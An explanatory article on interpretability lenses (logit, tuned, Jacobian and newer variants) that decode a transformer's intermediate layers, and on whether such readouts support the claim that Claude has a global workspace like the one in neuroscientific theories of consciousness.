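# What decoding a language model's intermediate layers can show about its cognitive architecture

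## Transformers, layer decoding and workspace theory: the background

Layer decoding is a family of techniques for translating a language model's internal activity into words before the model has finished computing. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, transforms them through dozens of successive layers, and turns the result into a prediction of the next word. A decoder applied at a middle layer gives a ranked list of words for that point in the computation. Sometimes the list contains a word that appears in neither the model's input nor its subsequent output.

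Researchers use such lists to find out what a model is computing. Some also use them to infer how the model is organised, for example that information must pass through a bottleneck or that many internal processes use one shared store. In July 2026, a team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued that Claude has such a shared store. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), compared it with the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists posit in the human brain. Judging the comparison takes some knowledge of how these models work and of what the neuroscientists meant.

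### How a transformer processes text

Today's large language models are mostly transformers, a type of neural network that takes in text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. At the start, this vector encodes little more than which token it belongs to. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so the residual stream at any depth is a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers have no other way to pass results to one another.

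A model stacks many layers of the same design (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96), and each has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. For position $i$, a head gives a weight $A_{ij}$ to every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and adds to the residual stream at $i$ the vector

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, the matrix $W_V$ selects what the head reads there, and $W_O$ determines how the head writes it at the destination. Training fixes the matrices, but the head computes the weights $A_{ij}$ for each text from the vectors at positions $i$ and $j$.

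The other part of a layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, works on one position at a time. It typically has four times as many artificial neurons as the residual stream has entries. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the vector and adds a contribution to it. After the last layer, a matrix $W_U$, called the unembedding, turns the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The model gives tokens with higher scores a higher probability of coming next.

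Information therefore has two routes through the model. Every later layer can read what a layer writes at the same position, and it stays there unless a later layer cancels it by writing its negative. Attention also carries it to later positions in the text, never to earlier ones. Neither route runs from a later layer to an earlier one, so what layer 60 writes can reach layer 61 and above, at the same position or later ones, but it cannot affect layer 10 until the model has produced a token and read it as new input.

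Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a prompt from Gurnee and colleagues, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", with "8". The model makes that prediction at the final token, "is", which has no connection to animals, so attention must have brought in information from earlier words. Some layers may then get from web-spinning to a spider and later ones from a spider to eight, or the model may go directly from webs and legs to the number. The transformer's architecture allows both possibilities.

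### Two meanings of "architecture"

In engineering, a model's architecture is its wiring, which includes the number of layers, the width of the residual stream, the number of attention heads, and the rule that each layer adds its output to a running total. People choose all of this in advance. Training leaves the wiring unchanged but sets the weights, which start out random and produce gibberish. The trained weights give the model a functional organisation that nobody specified, including which components do what, which use one another's results, and whether there is any division of labour. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), an invited commentary on the Anthropic work, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache stress that Claude's initial design contains no separation between specialised modules and a workspace, and they credit training with producing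 that separation.

A transformer's architecture allows for a workspace but doesn't guarantee one. Every layer reads from the residual stream and writes to it, so many components share the same channel. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway up a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers contain as many again. But a single attention head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, and two heads can easily write to separate parts of the stream and never interact. A later component can always read what an earlier one wrote, but whether it does depends on the learned weights.

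Researchers use decoding as evidence about this learned organisation. They decode with a lens, a fixed map from an intermediate activation (the residual stream's value at one layer and position) to scores over the vocabulary. The resulting ranked list of tokens is called a readout. Lenses differ in how researchers build this map. Gurnee and colleagues built the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from the average effect of an activation on the model's current and later output tokens. On the web-spinning prompt, the readout at intermediate layers includes "spider".

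### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988 to explain conscious access, which is people's ability to report and reason with some of what their brains process without noticing the rest. In lectures at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) describes the model as many specialised processors working in parallel, such as those for recognising faces or for orientation in space. At any moment, a single coalition of processors sends its output to a workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all the others.

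*A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) divides the workspace process into uptake, which determines what enters the workspace, and broadcast, which sends the contents to a wide range of modules. It contrasts this design with one in which modules communicate directly in pairs. Connecting every pair of ten modules takes 45 two-way links, while connecting them all to a common workspace takes ten. However, contents then have to pass through the workspace in turn.

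In *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, Dehaene and Naccache (2001) set out a neural version of workspace theory, based on three findings. First, much processing happens without consciousness. Second, consciousness requires attention. Patients with hemineglect, a condition in which brain damage skews attention to the right, deny seeing a picture on the left when another appears beside it, yet the unseen picture still helps them recognise related words. Third, some tasks need consciousness, such as holding information over time and combining operations in new ways.

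In one experiment behind the first finding, volunteers judged whether a number was larger or smaller than five. Just before it appeared, the experimenters flashed another number, masked and too brief to be seen consciously. The hidden number sped up the response, especially when it was close in value to the visible one, and produced activity in the motor cortex before the main response. So a content can be processed for meaning and begin to prepare a movement while remaining unavailable for report. Evidence that a content affects what a language model does is therefore not enough to show that the content is in a workspace.

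According to Dehaene and Naccache, a content reaches more of the brain when it becomes conscious. Attention amplifies the neurons that represent it into a brain-wide state of coherent activity, and neurons with long-distance connections make it available to memory, evaluation and intentional action. In their 2026 commentary, they describe the onset as "ignition", a sudden, self-amplifying jump in activity about 250 milliseconds after the stimulus. A stimulus exactly at the threshold may or may not trigger ignition. Not every neuroscientist accepts the theory, and there are rival accounts of conscious access.

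Applied to machines, the theory yields four conditions, each building on the ones before:

1. Modules. The system has several specialised subsystems that can work in parallel. They need not be sealed off from one another, and no designer need have assigned their jobs.
2. A bottleneck. The workspace holds less than the modules can collectively supply, so something has to select what gets in.
3. Global broadcast. Every module can take input from the workspace, including the modules that handle incoming data.
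4. State-dependent selection. What enters depends on the system's current state as well as on new input, so that the workspace can call on one module after another in the course of a task. Someone planning a dinner checks the fridge, then remembers a guest's allergy, then thinks again about the menu.

A transformer's wiring makes global broadcast the hardest condition to meet. A system can have modules and a bottleneck if it passes many inputs through a narrow store to several outputs, but its broadcast is global in the theory's sense only if the store also sends information back to the input side. Within a single pass, a transformer's later layers send nothing back to earlier ones.

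### What the Anthropic team claimed

Gurnee and colleagues claimed that a small part of Claude's internal activity plays a role analogous to the workspace. They call this part the J-space, and it consists of the activations that can be built by adding together a few of the directions that the J-lens associates with single tokens. In experiments mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found that the model can report the contents of the J-space, change them on instruction, reason with them and use the same content for many purposes, while much routine processing does not depend on them. They found this behaviour in layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. They did not show that the rest of the model consists of encapsulated modules, meaning self-contained processors with distinct jobs. The broadcast they document happens within one upward pass, without recurrent loops like the brain's.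 They saw some competition for entry but left open whether it resembles ignition, and they took no position on whether Claude has experiences. Their working definition of "workspace-like" is a list of functional properties that requires neither modules nor feedback, so the paper's title is stronger than its text when judged by the four conditions.

### Five claims that are easily run together

At least five different claims lie between "the lens shows this word" and "the model has a workspace", and each needs its own evidence.

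The weakest is that a content is *decodable*, meaning that some decoder can recover it from an activation, whether or not the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the readouts both when the model had to name the language and when it only had to continue the text. They then swapped the activation's coordinates on the "Spanish" and "French" directions and left everything else unchanged. The model now answered "French" when asked for the language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Continuing in Spanish requires information about the language, but the model was not getting it from the component that the lens had decoded.

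A content is *causally used* when changing it changes the later computation in the way we would expect from the content. On the web-spinning prompt, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Crude damage to the activation might also have changed the answer, but it would have been unlikely to produce the number of legs an ant has. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company's summary for general readers, compares a readout without causal influence to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

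A *capacity-limited* store can hold only a small amount at once. The J-lens has one direction for every token in the vocabulary, but in the relevant layers of Sonnet 4.5, only about 25 are typically active at one position, and the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in the activations. The store is therefore small, but it is a bottleneck only if information must pass through it to reach certain processes. Its size alone cannot establish that, because information could also reach those processes by other routes.

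*Broadcast* means that many different processes receive and use the same content. The spider result is compatible with a connection between just two components, one that identifies the animal and one that looks up its number of legs. Gurnee and colleagues' country example is stronger evidence of broadcast because one edit redirected three computations. They replaced "France" with "China" in the same way for prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, and the model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. But three facts about a country are a narrow sample of what a model can do, and in the theory, broadcast reaches every module.

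To be *part of a workspace*, a content must meet all of these conditions and must also have competed for entry. Forty formulas in a spreadsheet may read the same cell, which is a kind of broadcast, but nothing competes to get into the cell. Dehaene and Naccache mention the well-known finding that viewers absorbed in another task can fail to see a person dressed as a gorilla. In the theory's terms, the gorilla lost the competition for entry, and those viewers cannot mention it or act on it. A viewer who notices the gorilla can do both, and can remember it the next day. Entering a workspace makes a content available for wide use, but a content can also be widely used without having entered one. A particular lens may not be able to identify everything a workspace holds. The J-lens has one direction per token, so a concept such as "prompt injection", which takes two tokens, can appear only in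 pieces.

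## How the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses read a layer

A language model already has a decoder for its last layer, the unembedding $W_U$. Before applying it, the model normalises the final vector, which rescales the numbers to a standard size. Afterwards, a function called softmax turns the token scores into probabilities without changing their order. The three best-known lenses reuse this decoder on earlier layers. Given a vector $h_\ell$ from layer $\ell$, they all compute

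$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(M_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix $M_\ell$ and the constant vector $b_\ell$ replace every layer between $\ell$ and the end of the model. The lenses differ only in how researchers choose $M_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, and this choice can affect whether the top token for a puzzle about planets is "Mars" or "red".

### The logit lens

Because the residual stream is a running total, the final vector $h_L$ equals the vector at layer $\ell$ plus whatever the remaining layers add:

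$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k \ge \ell} F_k$$

Here $F_k$ is the contribution of layer $k$. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe the logit lens as what is left when we set all of those contributions to zero. Then $M_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, $b_\ell$ is zero, and the readout is

$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

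The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist is credited with introducing the logit lens in 2020. On GPT-2, the decoded probabilities moved fairly steadily towards the model's final answer from layer to layer.

The logit lens needs no training, but it assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, so that the direction for "spider" at the last layer also represents "spider" halfway up. That is reasonable near the top of the model, where few layers remain. Lower down, later layers may still have to move the information into a different direction before the unembedding can use it. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the Hugging Face site, shows this in Gemma 3 4B, a small open 34-layer model from Google. On the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens gave fillers such as "been" and "not" at the lower layers examined. "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer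 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues changed the logit lens in two ways. Layers do not add zero on average, so they put in a learned constant $b_\ell$ for the missing contributions. They also put in a learned matrix $A_\ell$ to translate from one layer's coordinates to those of the last:

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The tuned lens learns a separate $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ for each layer while the model stays frozen. Training minimises the KL divergence between the lens's output and the model's final prediction, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from the other. Because the target is the model's prediction and not the correct answer, training doesn't reward the lens for learning things that the model itself hasn't learned.

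Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to follow a prediction as it forms. They think of each layer as revising a guess about the next token, and their lens recovers that guess much more accurately than the logit lens does. It doesn't require layers to share the same coordinates, but it still predicts the model's final output from each layer. It can therefore use anything in a layer's vector that helps predict that output, including information that later layers have not yet used to work out the answer.

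### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens starts from a question about cause and effect. Suppose we change the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ by a small amount $\delta$. The remaining layers carry the change to the final vector at the same position and, through attention, to the final vectors at later positions $t'$. For small changes, the effect is approximately linear:

$$\Delta h_{L,t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

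The matrix of derivatives on the right is the Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in the $i$-th number of the final vector per unit change in the $j$-th number of the earlier vector.

A Jacobian computed on one text describes that text only. For a single fixed input it can be very accurate: *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) reports that a Jacobian reproduces a model's output almost exactly if one treats the nonlinear terms as constants. But it mixes the model's general tendency to talk about a concept with the particular use it is making of the concept at that moment. Gurnee and colleagues wanted only the general tendency, so they averaged over positions and over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each:

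$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

This gives one matrix per layer, which they then apply to any activation from that layer:

$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The rows of $W_U J_\ell$ are the J-lens vectors, one for each token. Apart from the normalisation, a token's score is the inner product of its J-lens vector with the activation, so a token ranks high when the activation points strongly in the direction of its vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that, even after averaging, each vector is the direction in which a small push raises the token's score fastest, on average over contexts.

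The derivative describes small changes, but the lens multiplies $J_\ell$ by the whole activation, which is not small, so the product is a poor estimate of the model's eventual output on this particular text. It is better read as a list of words that the activation would tend to make the model say, now or later, in a typical text. On the Gemma prompt, the Jacobian lens gave "spiders" at layer 21, about five layers before the logit lens showed the animal, and ranked it first at layers 22 to 24. At layer 25, it gave "legs" and "claws" instead.

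### A worked example with two numbers

A toy model without normalisation has two numbers in its residual stream and two tokens in its vocabulary. The unembedding vector is $(1,0)$ for "cat" and $(0,1)$ for "dog". At a middle layer, the activation is $h = (2,1)$.

The logit lens scores "cat" at 2 and "dog" at 1, so it reads "cat", with a probability of 73%. Now suppose that the remaining layers do nothing but swap the two numbers. The Jacobian is then the same for every text, and

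$$J h = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Jacobian lens gives "dog", the word the model later outputs. A tuned lens would learn the same matrix and give the same word. When later layers only rearrange information, either method can undo the rearrangement.

The two differ once later layers compute something. Let the first number now stand for "Mars" and the second for "red". At the middle layer, the Mars number is 1 in one out of a hundred texts and 0 in the others, and the red number is always 0. A later neuron looks up the planet's colour. If the Mars number exceeds 0.5, the neuron adds four times the excess to the red number. Everything else passes through unchanged. On a text about Mars, $(1,0)$ becomes $(1,2)$, and the model outputs "red".

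A tuned lens learns that a Mars number of 1 goes with a final red score of 2. It therefore reads "red" at a layer where nothing has yet looked up the colour. For the Jacobian lens, a small increase in the Mars number raises the final Mars score by the same amount in every text. It raises the red score four times as fast, but only in the one text out of a hundred where the neuron is active, and that averages out to 0.04:

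$$J h = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.04 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.04 \end{pmatrix}$$

So the Jacobian lens reads "Mars", which is the content present before the lookup, while the tuned lens correctly predicts the output. But the averaging can also hide content. If the Mars number affected the model's words only in rare contexts, its entry in the matrix would shrink too.

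### How the three compare on Claude

Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in Sonnet 4.5. On a two-step prompt about the colour of Mars, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively higher layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way up the model. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

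A systematic comparison used six sets of prompts on which the model has to work out a known concept that is neither in the input nor the next token. A concept counted as recovered at $k$ if it was among the lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer, at a position fixed in advance. The score is the area under the curve of recovery rate against $\log k$, and it reaches 1 if the lens always ranks the concept first. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on the multihop and association prompts and substantial on the others. The tuned lens scored lowest.

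An online tutorial, *The Jacobian lens*, ran the same six sets on a small model and published its scores for two of the lenses:

| Prompt set | What the model must work out | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | the intended spelling of a misspelt word | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | an intermediate result in arithmetic | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Multihop | the middle link of a two-step question | 0.530 | 0.262 |
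| Multilingual | a concept in English, from a prompt in another language | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Association | a concept that a passage evokes without naming | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | a rhyme word for the coming line | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The order is the same as in Claude, but the last two rows are close to zero for both lenses. A small model may not plan its rhymes, so a low score alone doesn't show whether the plan is absent or the lens failed to detect it.

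Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the directions behind the readouts affect the model's output. On multihop prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the logit or tuned lens's direction. In all three sizes of Claude they tried, swapping one concept's coordinate for another's also changed the answer to the expected one substantially more often with the Jacobian lens's vectors than with the other lenses' vectors.

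The ranking reversed when the lenses were scored on agreement with the model's next-token prediction. The tuned lens was the best at every depth and the Jacobian lens was the worst, behind even the uncorrected logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider the Jacobian lens's low agreement a merit, since they did not design it to predict the next token. Their six prompt sets are biased in the same direction, because a lens scores well on them by finding words that the model is not about to say. Two of the sets place the readout at a full stop or a line break, where the next token has little to do with the content, and there the tuned lens, which was not designed to find such words, recovered almost nothing.

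The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that the logit and tuned lenses estimate what the model will predict, while the Jacobian lens is meant to reveal what the model is computing. This slightly overstates what the Jacobian lens can show. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) more cautiously treats the lens's readouts as descriptions of what a state disposes the model to say. On that view, a readout is neither a next-token prediction nor evidence that the model uses the decoded content.

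How much the three lenses agree also varies with depth. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, they agree on almost nothing, and none gives meaningful words. The tuned lens still predicts better than the logit lens there, but Gurnee and colleagues traced the whole advantage to the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input and amounts to guessing common tokens. Between about 38% and 58% of the way through the model, the Jacobian lens starts to recover intermediate concepts that the logit lens mostly misses. From about 62%, those two increasingly agree while the tuned lens keeps giving the likely output, and in the last few layers all three converge on the next token. The logit lens is therefore a fair substitute for the Jacobian lens in the upper half of the model, and Gurnee and colleagues say they find it very useful in practice.

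The Jacobian lens performs worse than the logit lens in some models and layers. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a test of both lenses on language models connected to an image encoder. It measured how often a lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on the parts of an image that showed a dog, minus how often it did so on parts that showed a cat. In one model, the Jacobian lens distinguished the two animals starting at the first layer, while the logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50. In three Qwen models, however, the Jacobian lens did poorly at most depths, and the logit lens did better in late layers.

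### What the averaging favours

Why should an average of derivatives, taken over unrelated texts, say anything about the text at hand? Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, answer with a result from statistics called Stein's lemma. Let $f(h)$ be the average of the model's present and future final vectors, given the activation $h$. If activations followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, then

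$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the best straight-line fit from activations to future outputs. The Jacobian lens would then be a kind of regression, and more similar to the tuned lens than it appears. Yan and colleagues also derive the error that arises when activations are not Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, both this error and the error from treating a curved function as straight grow with distance from the final layer, which is consistent with the poor readouts in early layers.

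Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that real activations are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The Mars example supports their objection. It uses a number that is nearly always 0 and occasionally 1, which is also far from Gaussian, and the regression slope for "red" was 2 while the average derivative was 0.04. The difference that Gurnee and colleagues measured between the tuned and Jacobian lenses also supports the objection, but less clearly, because the tuned lens targets only the next token and the Jacobian lens includes later ones.

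Ostrow and colleagues offer a different account. For any direction $v$ of length 1, the strength with which the lens transmits it is a product of three factors:

$$\lVert J_\ell v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The factor $a$ is the average size of the effect on the final layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1: $\rho_\tau$ measures how consistent the effect is across later positions, and $\rho_c$ measures how consistent it is across contexts. A document's topic has a steady effect over many positions, so it scores high on $\rho_\tau$, while a word's grammatical type matters only briefly and scores low. The lookup from Mars to red scores low on $\rho_c$ because it happens in few contexts.

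They tested the theory on an artificial prediction task in which they could adjust how long a hidden state persisted and how fast it changed. The lens responded as predicted for both an ideal predictor and a small trained transformer. They take no side on whether the lens finds a global workspace, but the formula affects how to weigh the evidence for one. The lens favours content with large, lasting and consistent effects on the model's output, so some of the breadth that researchers later observe in J-lens content may come from how the lens selects it.

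The average also doesn't show where the effects occur. Yan and colleagues measured the size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions and found that a small minority of pairs accounted for most of the total. Some were near-diagonal pairs, which link a position to itself or its close neighbours and mainly help predict the next few tokens. Others involved particular positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones. When they built the lens from only the strongest 10% to 20% of positions, it recovered intermediate concepts better. They then tried to separate short-range prediction from concept readout by including or excluding the near-diagonal pairs, but the two abilities improved or worsened together.

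Gurnee and colleagues tried variants such as holding attention patterns fixed, counting only the current position, or only later ones, but the results changed little. The amount of text also matters little, as ten prompts were enough to beat the other two lenses.

### Probes and decoders that write sentences

A lens's output is limited to words in the model's vocabulary, while a supervised probe uses labels that a researcher has chosen. The researcher collects activations with known labels, such as positive and negative reviews, and trains a small classifier to tell them apart. A probe can therefore detect things that have no convenient one-word name, but only those someone thought to look for. According to a teaching chapter from the Bau Lab, a probe's success also may not reflect how the model does its own task, because the classifier may have learned a pattern that the model doesn't use.

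Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, insert an activation into a language model and prompt the model to describe it. They can produce whole phrases with little preparation, but a fluent model may produce a plausible description whatever it receives. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) cites earlier work in which familiar word associations overrode the information in the inserted activation.

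To guard against this, natural language autoencoders use one model to describe the activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. A good reconstruction suggests that the words carry information about the activation. But because the two models train together, they could produce descriptions that help the second model but are false when read as English. Gurnee and colleagues raise this risk in explaining why their own sentence-writing decoder, the oracle lens, uses a reconstructor that they train beforehand and then freeze. The oracle lens produces phrases such as "blackmail or expose his personal life" where the Jacobian lens shows only the fragment "black". After rescaling, its phrases account for an average of 31% of the variance in the activations, considerably less than natural language autoencoders achieve.

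### Lenses for longer concepts

Researchers can also extend the list of words a lens covers, without going as far as having it write sentences. The template lens, also from Gurnee and colleagues, covers about 12,700 words. For each word, Claude writes short passages that lead up to the word without using it. The researchers average the model's activations at the ends of those passages, subtract the average for other words, and correct for the directions in which activations vary most in general. This gives one vector for the whole word, however many tokens it has. On prompts with unspoken concepts of one to four tokens, the Jacobian lens got sharply worse as the concept got longer, but the template lens did not. However, much like the tuned lens, the template lens is built from contexts in which the model is about to produce the word, and it sometimes gives the answer too early in the same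 way.

Gong and colleagues avoid the fixed list with a method called Concept Lens. In one of their examples, a model has to infer "black hole" before it can answer "event horizon", and the Jacobian lens shows only "black". Concept Lens gives the model that fragment along with the original prompt and has it propose complete phrases. It then places each phrase in a neutral text and takes the activations that follow. The phrase's score depends on how closely its effect on the final layer matches that of the original activation, regardless of how easy the phrase was to guess.

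On 2,400 fill-in prompts in each of five models, the right concept reached the top ten for 36.6% of prompts on average, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. Most failures came from the proposal step. When the researchers added the correct phrase to the candidates by hand, the scoring step ranked it in the top ten at least 80% of the time. The proposal step also uses information from outside the activation, because its input includes the prompt. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the concept 89.9% of the time, so a successful readout depends partly on what one could infer from the text alone.

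Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, adapted the Jacobian lens to models that take images as well as text. Image tokens far outnumber text tokens, so they gave each type equal weight in the average. They also found that the same uninformative words ranked near the top for every picture. Subtracting the mean activation over a set of ordinary photographs before applying the lens removed the part that all images share. The standard lens decodes the whole vector, including parts that are the same for every input.

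### A clearer view of the early layers

The Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model. Those layers may hold nothing that the model could put into words, or the lens may fail to find what they hold. In *R-lens*, Blank and colleagues (2026) suspected the lens, because its derivatives pass back through every later layer and errors can build up. Their R-lens follows the same recipe but changes the backward calculation, leaving the model's outputs unchanged. It treats the divisor in each normalisation step and the nonlinear factor in each neuron's response as constants, and it splits credit evenly where the model multiplies two signals together.

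On the word "sushi", in a prompt asking for the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens did not show it until layer 14. On the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, and the Jacobian lens never showed it at that position. The R-lens's advantage generally grew with model size, from none in the smallest models to the largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. Blank and colleagues also removed the directions for intermediate concepts on 30 two-step questions. In nearly all models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the Jacobian-lens or logit-lens direction, although two of the smaller models were exceptions when the removal covered only the first half of the layers.

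The R-lens matrix no longer contains the model's true derivatives, so a high score does not simply mean an average first-order effect on the output, and the case for the lens's directions rests on ablations like these. Still, the result bears on where a workspace could begin. Gurnee and colleagues start theirs about 38% of the way up Sonnet 4.5, below which the Jacobian lens shows no coherent words. If a modified lens finds "Japan" at layer 2 of another model, the absence of readable words in early layers is weak evidence that they hold no verbalisable content. But finding the word there does not yet show that many processes share it.

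## How a readout can mislead about what a layer contains

The R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 of a model where the Jacobian lens did not show it until layer 14. Either the Jacobian lens missed a country that was already there, or the R-lens displayed one that the model had not yet worked out. The first error would be a false absence, where the layer holds content that the readout omits, and the second would be a false presence, where the readout shows content that the layer does not hold. A false presence can also occur because the lens would produce the same word for almost any input. Both errors can distort claims about a model's organisation, because researchers base those claims on comparisons of readouts across layers.

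### Content that a lens misses

The logit lens shows steady progress across layers in GPT-2, but not in every model. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found that it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. The tuned lens gave sensible predictions from the same vectors, so the problem was with the logit lens. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top token was often just the input token. Someone relying on the logit lens might conclude that GPT-2 forms its prediction gradually across its layers while BLOOM forms its prediction only near the end.

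Belrose and colleagues attribute poor logit-lens results both to the drift in coordinates between layers and to a few entries of the residual stream that take very large values at some layers but not others. Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, makes the general point that an answer may still be decodable from a layer where the logit lens gives a poor result.

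The Jacobian lens corrects for drifting coordinates, but its averaging creates false absences of another kind. In the Mars example, an effect that occurred in few texts shrank in the average. An effect that occurs in every text can vanish completely if its sign varies. Suppose that a number $x$ in the residual stream is 1 when a switch is up and −1 when it is down. Half of all texts state that "up" means the lamp is on, and the other half that "up" means it is off. Let $k$ be 1 in the former texts and −1 in the latter, so that the model's score for the word "on" is

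$$s = kx$$

The derivative of $s$ with respect to $x$ is $k$, and its average over texts is

$$J = \tfrac{1}{2}(+1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) = 0$$

The lens multiplies $x$ by zero, so it never shows anything about the lamp, even though setting $x$ to zero would remove the model's answer in every text. If three quarters of the texts used the ordinary rule, the average multiplier would be 0.5, and the lens would give the right word in those texts and the wrong word in the rest. The same averaging can therefore also make the lens show something that isn't there.

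Ostrow and colleagues built a task in which the input shows a hidden two-valued state, and a separate "key" determines whether it shows the state itself or the opposite. For an ideal predictor, the consistency factor $\rho_c$ equals the average of the key, so when the key is +1 and −1 equally often, the factor is zero and the lens does not show the state. The cancellation was much weaker in a two-layer transformer trained on the task. The lens still ranked the states in the predicted order, but the consistency for the balanced key was far above zero. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may favour information whose effect does not depend on context.

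A model could combine a switch's position with the rule for how it controls a lamp, creating a new direction for "lamp on" that has the same effect in every text. The Jacobian lens would show "on" from the layer where the model combines them, even though the switch's position was available from the start. The depth at which a word first appears may therefore mark a change of format that happens long after the information arrived.

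An activation's effects can also alternate in sign along the text. If it raises a word's score at the next token, lowers it at the one after, and so on, the average over later positions is close to zero. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses whose weights on later positions follow a wave. At the highest frequency, the weights alternate between +1 and −1, so the alternating effects add up. On their artificial task, these lenses picked out the fast-changing states that the standard average suppresses. The researchers expect such lenses to help with syntax, which changes from word to word.

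### Content that a lens adds

The tuned lens's early "red" on the Mars prompt is a false presence. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens returned whitespace on a poem and on a face drawn in text characters, and the next letter on a protein sequence. "Mars" and other intermediate concepts appeared in some of its readouts, but ranked below the likely outputs. Someone who looked only at the top token would place the answer in too early a layer and miss the step that led to it.

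In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from a learned constant that carries no information about the text. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the constant, the two lenses gave almost identical readouts in those layers.

The constant helps because the logit lens systematically favours some tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues compared the lens's average distribution over tokens with the model's own and found a gap of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The same gap between a small and a large Pythia model's outputs was 0.0068 bits. Adding a constant can correct this average bias, so predictions decoded from an early layer can improve even if the layer has not begun to predict anything.

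The Jacobian lens has no learned constant, but the activation itself contains a part that acts like one. Let $\mu$ be the average activation at a layer and $d = h - \mu$ the part that distinguishes the present text. Leaving normalisation aside, the score of a token with J-lens vector $v$ is

$$v \cdot h = v \cdot \mu + v \cdot d$$

The term $v \cdot \mu$ is the same for every text, so a token for which it is large will rank high in every text. *Trying to grok Anthropic's global workspace paper*, a LessWrong post, objects that the lens treats the whole activation as a small departure from zero, when nothing makes zero the natural baseline. Subtracting the average, as Huang and Wang did for photographs, removes the constant term.

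Subtracting an average may not be enough. The template lens already does this, yet Gurnee and colleagues found that a few words still ranked high on many apparently unrelated transcripts. Removing those words from the vocabulary worked, but they admit that it is not a principled solution.

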